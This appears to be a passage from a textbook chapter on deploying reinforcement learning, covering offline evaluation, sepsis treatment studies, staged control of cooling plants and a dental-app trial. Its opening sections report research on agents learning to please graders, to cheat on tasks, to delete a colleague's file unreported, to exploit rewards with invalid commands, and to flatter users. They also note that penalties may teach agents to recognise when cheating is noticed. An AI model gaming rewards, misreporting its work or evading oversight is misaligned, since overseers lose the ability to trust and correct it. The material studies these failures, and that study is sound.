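$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{copy 1}} - \text{rate}_{\text{copy 2}}$$

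If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users instead would have a negative gap. Having the grader disagree with another party matters because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The gap grew over the run, but it stayed near zero when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. As a check, they measured an open model before and after another group had trained it to exploit rewards. Its gap on one style rose from 33 to 86 points.

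The same method revealed a problem with honesty. In one test, the agent had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, much more than the early version's did.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency is in released models. They do show a weakness in the penalty calculation, which treats $q$ as fixed. A penalty can teach an agent to stop cheating or to recognise when a grader is likely to notice. If the agent learns the latter, $q$ rises, and a penalty that was large enough at first no longer deters cheating.

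### Cheating rates in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. The figures below for the Claude models and the two highest rates come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

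| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best models rarely cheat, so frequent cheating is not inevitable, and rates can vary widely even within one company, as they do among Google's three models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan still wants rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

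Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because each test offers its own opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier set of tasks, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 older models. The higher rates in the new tracker therefore don't show that newer models are more prone to cheating. A company choosing a model should treat the ranking as a first guide and measure cheating on its own tasks.

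### Users as a source of reward

A simulated coding task can reproduce the computer quite well, but not the person who asked for the work. Cursor therefore also trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions.
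2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model.
4. The new version takes a set of standard tests, and Cursor releases it if it shows no significant decline.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Training on data from older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but useful for a product with many users. But the first two measures are probably close to the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

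Composer also learned to exploit the reward by deliberately issuing invalid tool commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained such a command. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. An invalid command avoids this penalty because it removes the example from training. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

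In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

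### What users notice and what they like

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with when real people need the work done. Cheating in a simulation only raises the model's score, whereas users complain, so every exploit is in effect reported as a bug. The argument is plausible for code that doesn't run, since most users react within an hour of a suggested edit.

Cursor's examples support the argument less well. The data pipeline discarded the evidence of the broken commands, so they earned no penalty however annoyed users were. In the second case, a graph of editing rates revealed the problem. In both cases, engineers had to find and fix a fault in how the system turned users' reactions into rewards.

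Users may also reward responses that please them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

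A small shift in the weights of a combined reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.05 higher than a flattering one, while 75% of users approve of the flattering reply and 65% approve of the frank one. Adding the approval rate with a weight above 0.5 gives the flattering reply the higher total reward.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it.

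People exposed the fault within days, which partly supports Cursor's argument, but they did so by complaining publicly about whole conversations, whereas ratings of single replies had helped cause the problem. A developer who trains on user reactions therefore needs to read complaints and review finished work separately from the reward. This matters most for faults that users can't see when they react, such as a security hole in working code. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will soon work for hours between reactions, so users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. These judgements should be more informative but fewer, and a security hole may still go unnoticed for months.

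## Testing a policy before it takes control

A hospital can't give a policy control of patients' drugs, watch how they react and replace it within hours, as a software company can when it releases a model. Before a policy acts on the real system, its designers can test it in a simulator or estimate its return from offline data logged under another policy. They can also use *shadow running*, in which the policy makes recommendations from live data while someone else decides.

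### From simulated traffic to the highway

Simulation works best when engineers can record how the real system behaves and reproduce it, as they can with dense traffic. When one driver brakes, the next often brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels back along the road and wastes fuel. A few automated cars can damp these waves by driving more steadily than people do. In November 2022, Jang and colleagues put controllers trained by reinforcement learning into 100 cars on Interstate 24 in Nashville. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), this was the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

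The reward had conflicting terms for energy use, comfort, safety and ordinary driving habits. A car uses the least energy when it stands still, and when the energy term was too large, simulated cars learned to stop in the middle of the highway. The team prevented this by setting a minimum and maximum gap to the car ahead. It also penalised each controlled car for the fuel used by drivers behind it, because otherwise the car could save its own fuel by making them use more.

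Choosing the gap is a compromise too. If the car ahead slows from 20 to 10 metres per second for ten seconds, a follower that holds its speed gets 100 metres closer. It needs a gap larger than that to avoid braking, but other drivers will move into a gap that large. The controller also had little warning of a wave, since it received only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them.

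*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulator that reproduces recorded highway journeys in a single lane. This is much faster than simulating a whole road, but no other car can cut in, so leaving a large gap to the car ahead looks better than it is. The researchers therefore added a model of lane changes, fitted to data.

Researchers tested policies outside the simulator at increasing scale. On a scaled-down testbed, Jang and colleagues found that a policy trained with random noise, a form of domain randomisation, cut travel time in a roundabout scenario by 5% compared with one trained without it. Lichtlé and colleagues ran controllers learned from recorded journeys in real cars on a freeway. After the 100-car test, the researchers reported in 2025 a trend of 15% to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. This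 is encouraging evidence that policies can transfer from simulation to the road, but the researchers calculated fuel use from camera recordings of the traffic, and cars near a controlled car may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Learning from logs alone

Nobody has a faithful simulator of a critically ill patient, so an agent that recommends treatment may have to learn entirely from hospital records. This is *offline learning*. Many algorithms for it estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, by repeatedly applying the update

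$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every available action, including those that nobody took in the logs. Suppose doctors gave 900 patients a low dose of a drug, 100 a medium dose and none a high dose, and the estimated returns for the low and medium doses are 60 and 65. A neural network that extends the trend will estimate 70 for the high dose, although that dose damages the heart and its true return is 20. An agent that could act would try the high dose and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't, and the update passes the error back to every earlier state that can lead to this one.

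Random errors cause the same problem. If ten untried actions are all worth 50, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the highest estimate is almost certainly 60. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost certainly pick one that is overestimated. Logs from real systems make this worse because operators have good reason not to experiment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that such logs cover very little of the possible states and actions.

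The simplest remedy is to let the agent choose only among actions that appear often enough in the logs, which in the example leaves only the medium dose. Another is to penalise the policy for moving away from the logged behaviour, which serves as a reference policy. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, lowers the estimated value of actions that appear rarely or never in the logs. Designers can also train several networks to estimate each action's value and use the lowest estimate. With each remedy, designers have to decide how cautious to make the agent, because too much caution produces an agent that only copies the doctors.

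### Estimating a return by reweighting the logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from trajectories that another policy produced. The most direct method gives more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would have produced more often. As Gazi and colleagues set out, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. For a policy π,

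$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Let $b$ be the policy that produced the logs, here the clinicians' habits. Dividing the trajectory's probability under π by its probability under $b$ cancels every term that describes the patient's body, which nobody knows, and leaves only the choices:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

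*Importance weighting* then computes the expected return of π as the average of $w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over the logged trajectories, where $G(\tau)$ is a trajectory's return.

Suppose clinicians chose a treatment 10% of the time at each of three steps, and the new policy always chooses it. Only one record in a thousand (0.1³) matches the new policy at all three steps. In a set of 5,000 records, about five match and each has a weight of 1,000, while the rest have a weight of zero. If four of those five patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, but if one more of them had died, it would be 60%.

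By chance, seven records might match instead of five. If six of those patients survived, the estimate is 6 × 1,000 / 5,000, or 120%, which is impossible. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 6/7, or 86%. This keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces a small bias, and the estimate still depends on seven patients. Longer treatment makes matches rarer. Even if clinicians agree with the policy 95% of the time, only about one record in 470 matches over 120 hourly decisions.

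Importance weighting works only if clinicians sometimes took each action the new policy would take. It also requires the probability that they chose each action. Software can log these probabilities exactly when it makes the decisions, but researchers have to estimate them for doctors. In the example, an estimate of 12% instead of 10% lowers the weight from 1,000 to 579.

The records must also contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that half are severely ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% for the severe cases and from 20% to 10% for the mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 210 die, or 42%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 140 die, or 28%. The drug prevents one death for every ten patients treated,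 but it appears harmful in the records. Adding more records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Models and doubly robust estimates

A *model-based* estimate uses the logs to learn how the state changes and what reward follows, then runs the new policy in the learned model. A related method skips the simulation and fits the new policy's expected return directly. Both methods use every record, so their estimates fluctuate much less, but they depend on accurate predictions for the actions the new policy prefers, and the logs may contain little data on those actions.

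A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them. For a single decision and $n$ patients, it is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\,\big(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s_i)$ is the model's prediction for patient $i$ under the new policy, and $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ is its prediction for the treatment the patient received. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients received the treatment that the new policy would always give, and each of those 100 has a weight of 10. The model predicts 70% survival, but 75 of the 100 survived, so the correction raises the estimate by 5 percentage points, to 75%. If the model had predicted 75%, its errors would have averaged zero, and wrong weights would not have harmed the estimate.

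| Estimate | What has to be right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The probabilities of the logged actions | A few records decide the result |
| Model-based | Predictions for the new policy's actions | Confident errors about rare actions |
| Doubly robust | Either of these | Both are wrong, or a few weights are huge |

None of them can recover a cause of death that the hospital didn't record.

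A policy's estimated return can depend more on the evaluation method than on the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) compared a learned policy with clinicians by all three methods. The learned policy scored higher each time: 9.18 against 8.60 by weighted importance sampling, 18.42 against 17.76 by a fitted return, and 17.80 against 17.50 by a doubly robust estimate. But the clinicians' return more than doubles from the first method to the second, even though the records come from the clinicians themselves. Unless the methods measured different quantities, at least one of them is off by far more than the difference between the policies.

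### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that organs fail, and doctors give intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain and doctors must choose them repeatedly, so the problem looks well suited to reinforcement learning.

In the best-known attempt, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a policy for these doses from intensive-care records. They used returns between −100 and +100 to represent survival to 90 days. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, a patient with an 80% chance of survival has an expected return of 60 before discounting. They estimated that the policy's treatments were on average reliably better than the clinicians'. In a separate set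 of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the policy's recommendations.

Jeter and co-authors (2019) challenged the result, and Komorowski's team published a more detailed account of the method in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The survival reward states the goal well, but it is a poor signal to learn from because a single outcome at 90 days is the only feedback on every dose. A patient may receive excellent care in the first week and die of something else in the eighth.

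The link between matching doses and survival is also weak evidence that the policy helps. Doctors raise the dose when a patient isn't responding, often for reasons visible at the bedside but absent from the records. These patients' doses end up far from the recommendation, and the patients are more likely to die. Mortality would then be lowest near the recommended dose even if following the recommendation helped nobody. Importance weighting has the same weakness. In addition, when few records match a long series of recommended doses, a handful of patients can determine the policy's estimated advantage.

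### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied a narrower question, when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually give the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin as a second, but guidelines don't settle the timing. The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. It decides every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated the policy on records from other patients, including 10,217 at 227 other hospitals.

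The reward combines death in hospital with hourly changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The hourly terms make the reward much less sparse than one based on survival alone. According to *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), death subtracts 20 points and a fall in the norepinephrine dose adds 1, and such small rewards can add up to outweigh a death. Ignoring discounting and the other terms, a patient whose dose falls in 25 separate hours and who then dies scores 25 − 20 = 5. A patient whose dose falls in four separate hours and who survives scores 4, if survival itself adds no points.

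The norepinephrine term also favours vasopressin directly. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can often reduce the norepinephrine dose. The agent therefore earns reward for replacing one drug with the other, whether or not the patient is more likely to live.

In the records from other hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% under their doctors. Its estimated return, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients held back from the California data, the interval ran from −48 to 129, because a few hundred records are too few for a precise estimate.

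Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths directly, which is a useful check on a reward with so many other terms. When care matched the policy's recommendation, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, an odds ratio of 0.81. The result depended on the details of the analysis:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
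| Pittsburgh hospitals, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant | |
| Equal weights in the reward | Not significant | |

Some variation is expected, because changing the discount factor or the weights changes the policy. But Murray and colleagues observe that nobody had calibrated the reward's weights against data, and that equal weights made death count even less. They propose repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the other terms cannot exceed.

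The records also lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues say antibiotics were missing too. An unrecorded variable associated with both following the policy and dying, by a factor of 1.46 each, could explain the whole result. Good antibiotic treatment could plausibly have associations that strong. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

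### A trial with patients

In October 2026, a randomised trial called VASSPR reported on a closely related question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two recommendations, starting with one chosen at random. One was to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other was to wait until 0.4. Doctors did not have to follow either recommendation.

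The recommendations changed treatment. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. Across all 3,959 patients in the trial, 28-day mortality was 31.8% under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, a difference that was not significant. A rough calculation that ignores the grouping by hospital gives an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way, so the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit.

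An odds ratio of 0.81 would have lowered a death rate of 33.0% to about 28.5%. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one matched decisions hour by hour and counted deaths in hospital. VASSPR also tested fixed thresholds, while the learned policy uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. The policy might still identify the patients who benefit. But the trial weakens the broader conclusion many readers would have drawn from the logs, that doctors should start vasopressin earlier in most patients.

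| Claim | Evidence | Patients treated under the learned policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Clinician's doses are better than doctors' (2018) | Hospital logs | No |
| Care that matches the vasopressin policy goes with fewer deaths (2025) | Hospital logs | No |
| Starting vasopressin at a lower dose threshold doesn't significantly reduce deaths (2026) | Randomised trial | No, the trial used fixed thresholds |

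The Cleveland Clinic has planned a 300-patient pilot, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, but it too compares starting vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. To show that a learned policy saves lives, a trial would have to randomly assign patients or hospitals to use it.

### Shadow running

A shadow run reveals problems that don't show up in logs. For example, a blood result may be recorded under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A policy evaluated on those records receives the result an hour before any doctor could have seen it. A shadow run exposes this error immediately. Designers can also measure how often inputs are missing, whether recommendations arrive in time, and how often they differ from what people do.

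Cases where the policy and clinicians disagree deserve the closest attention. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom Kalimouttou and colleagues' policy also recommended it, only 14% started it in the hour the policy recommended. Experts could review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the policy. This would catch obviously dangerous recommendations, though experts may also reject a good one because it is unfamiliar.

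Shadow running can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the policy's advice. If the policy and the doctors agree on 900 of 1,000 decisions, the records for the other 100 show only what happened after the doctors' choices. The policy is also tested only in the situations that the doctors' choices lead to. Likewise, while a competent operator runs a plant, a controller that would let a pump overheat is never tested on an overheated pump.

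If the staff can see the recommendations, they may follow some of them, and the run then tests the staff and the policy together. Imperial College London has registered an observational study of a decision-support tool for sepsis doses. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists about 15 participants at two sites. A study that small can help refine a tool, but it can't measure an effect on deaths.

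### Omissions shared by training and testing

Each of these tests scores the policy by a measure that a person wrote. If the designer forgot an outcome when writing the reward and uses the same reward for the test, the score will omit that outcome too, even with a perfect simulator or a million records.

The vasopressin reward, for example, has no term for the drug's price or side effects. The agent was therefore not directly penalized for either, which may partly explain why it recommended the drug for 87% of patients. Comparing returns could reveal harm from the extra treatment only if that harm affected deaths, organ failure or another term in the reward. Kalimouttou and colleagues' check on deaths would also miss side effects that patients survive, and the records they used did not show how well survivors could later think or function.

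VASSPR's researchers wrote a separate list of safety outcomes. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* reports slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, under the early strategy, but no significant effect on the outcomes that matter most to patients. Peltan also mentioned the expense of infusions that patients may not need. Before deployment, designers can similarly ask people who did not write the reward, such as nurses and former patients, which outcomes the test should count. Their list may also have gaps, but probably not all the same ones as the reward.

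## Introducing the system and supervising it in use

A policy that has done well on logs and in a shadow run still has to take over from something, usually a set of rules and the people who look after them. If operators hand over control in stages, they can notice an omission in the reward while it is still easy to reverse. For a cooling plant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence for going further | Reasons to withdraw |
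|---|---|---|
| Operators approve each recommendation | Measured effects match the predicted ones, and operators can say why they rejected some | Recommendations that would break a limit; operators who approve everything unread |
| Control within narrow limits | Limits hold in varied weather, and deliberate tests of the fallback succeed | A serious breach; frequent returns to the old controller |
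| Wider control with automatic fallback | The fallback also works in real faults, and equipment shows no unusual wear | Drifting sensors; operators who keep switching the system off |
| Comparison with the old controller | Lower energy use at equal comfort, in every season | No saving after the cost of upkeep; more complaints |

Operators' approvals can't rule out a low rate of unsafe recommendations. If operators check 500 recommendations and find none unsafe, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so at that rate one or two would be unsafe. Direct control therefore needs automatic checks as well as a good record. Accurate forecasts don't justify direct control either. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a site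 saves.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind's neural networks began recommending settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, which operators vetted and applied. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) gives the objective as *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings stayed within the operating limits. The team tested the recommendations in a live data centre by switching them on and off, and found that they cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

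PUE is an underspecified objective because the electricity used by fans inside the servers counts as computing. Suppose the computers use 1,000 kilowatts and everything else uses 120, for a PUE of 1.12. If a warmer room saves 20 kilowatts of cooling but makes the server fans draw 30 more, the PUE improves to about 1.10 while total consumption rises from 1,120 to 1,130 kilowatts. Temperature limits restrict how warm a controller can make the room, but they don't remove the incentive to warm it.

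The operators asked for the next stage because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and set the equipment directly. It discarded actions whose effects the networks predicted with low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system checked it again. After a breach, the controls switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. The team also confined the system to a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for greater safety.

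Savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The baseline was the sites' performance before the system took control, so the figure may include other improvements made in the meantime. It also measures energy per unit of cooling, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the 40% claim lacks peer review and reproducibility.

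### A field study in two buildings

The best-documented trial came later, outside data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe working with Trane, which supplies building-management systems, to control the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. The team handled comfort and safety with constraints, 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on sensor readings, partly because they found it very hard to get people to name a penalty for each violation.

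At each step, the agent went through four operations:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. It removed every combination whose predicted readings came too close to a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
4. It chose the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement. On 5% of decisions it instead tried something promising but uncertain.

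To compare the agent with Trane's controller, the team alternated them daily for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, because a controller that takes over a warm building has to use extra energy to cool it. They then compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Trane's controller was a strong baseline, since the engineers had tuned it before the trial. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so a site in a hot climate may save less over a year.

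The constraints caused much of the trouble. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action. Comparing the agent's decisions with the old controller's also showed that the old controller sometimes did useful things that the agent's constraints prohibited. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. The agent kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

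If the agent broke a limit by more than the agreed tolerance or found no permitted action, the old controller took over automatically. The team and Trane could also disable the agent by hand if its recommendations worried them, and Trane's staff then had to flip a switch before it could resume. Requiring a manual restart is also sensible after an automatic handover, because an agent that restarted itself could keep repeating the same fault overnight.

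The old controller had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its logs predicted energy use well even though their predictions did not depend on the agent's actions. Such networks are useless for choosing between actions, but the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this problem. The team wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge of, for example, how much energy use should change if a chiller's target temperature rises by half a degree. They used the average result as the main criterion for releasing a new version. They also stopped training on the old logs, although these held about ten times as much data as the agent had collected.

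Sensors also drifted, and the temperature sensors in some chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to save energy by setting these chillers to 47 °F, so that the pipe's sensor read exactly 45 °F. This is good control if the pipe's sensor is accurate, but if it had been reading low, the water would have been too warm while every limit appeared to be satisfied. Operators therefore need to calibrate the sensors used to check the limits, especially when an agent runs right at those limits.

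### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers have since run in other production data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on logs, then let it control the fans and water valves of a commercial data centre's cooling units. Their reward was

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2 \sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3 \sum_m o_m - \beta_4 \sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

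Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of cooling unit $m$, $o_m$ is its valve opening, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving it. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in front of the servers, the two ρ's are temperature thresholds, the β's are weights, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power use grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80% speed uses only about half as much power as one at full speed.

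The temperature terms let the system trade overheating in one place against energy use and temperatures elsewhere. One sensor 5 degrees above the threshold adds about 5.0 to the first temperature sum, while eight sensors exactly at the threshold add 5.5. Other things being equal, the reward is therefore higher when one spot is badly overheated and seven are cool than when all eight are just acceptable.

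The system saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy in 2,000 hours of experiments without violating any safety or operating limit, a strong result for a policy learned from logs. But 2,000 hours is only 12 weeks, and seeing no violations in that time is still compatible with a true rate of about one a month.

Companies report similar progress. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot in one region that has controlled airflow directly since 2021, cutting fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. At the time, Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control systems, said in a press release that its agent had cut temperature overshoots in liquid-cooled AI data centres by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID controllers. The agent reacts to a rise in the computers' power draw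 before the coolant warms up. The cloud company CoreWeave is now installing it throughout its liquid-cooled sites. Smaller overshoots may save energy by allowing warmer cooling water, but the overshoot figures don't measure energy savings.

This has happened less in ordinary buildings. For commercial cooling, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the two experiments by Luo and colleagues, which it distinguishes from a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own core algorithm as similar to Google's.

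### Learning from people who can leave

When a system experiments on people, they can lose patience with it. Oralytics is a phone application linked to an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, it decides whether to send its user a message that encourages brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Oralytics on 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days.

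The learning algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, which treats each decision as a separate problem and ignores its effect on later ones. Left to itself, it would send a message whenever one helped that evening, even if frequent messages taught people to ignore the application. The designers therefore built the later harm into the reward:

$$R = Q - C$$

$Q$ measures the quality of the next brushing, and $C$ estimates the later harm from sending a message. Suppose a message adds 6 seconds of brushing tonight but makes the person less responsive, which loses 10 seconds over the following week. Judged by $Q$ alone, the message is worth sending, but it lowers $R$ by 4 points. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) keeps the original reward, without $C$, for evaluation. Booth and colleagues also recommend separating the reward used for learning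 from the one used for evaluation.

The designers had little evidence for setting that penalty. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the earlier study that informed the design recorded how 32 people brushed over 28 days but sent them no messages. The designers therefore couldn't use its data to estimate how quickly people tire of reminders.

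Exploration was also limited, because the algorithm made only 140 decisions per participant and every unhelpful message could drive someone away. It therefore pooled everyone's data in one shared model, which it updated weekly. It chose at random whether to send each message, with a probability that depended on the model's prediction of how helpful the message would be. Pooling loses some personal detail, but in simulations based on the trial it did slightly better than a separate model for each person, with an average brushing score of 69.7 versus 69.4.

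To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where messages had no effect in a given situation. In some situations, the real algorithm's estimates differed clearly from those in the simulated runs. It had learned that messages help in the evening if a person has been brushing for only about 28 seconds, has received few messages and did not open the application the day before. It had also learned that messages don't help in the morning if an engaged person already brushes for about 100 seconds. In a third situation, an equally convincing upward trend was probably due to chance, but an engineer who looked only at the trend would have counted it as a success. The trial's main analysis, which covers participants' health behaviour, is separate.

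The system had several fallbacks for software faults. Each morning it sent every phone a schedule for the full 70 days instead of a single decision, so when the service failed in November and again in January, the 23 or 24 people affected could continue on their last schedule. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent messages with a probability of one half. It did not learn from data that arrived damaged. The team logged every such event, and analysts need this record to know which policy was in use at each decision. The fallbacks did not protect the data of seven participants, which were stored incorrectly because of an engineering error.

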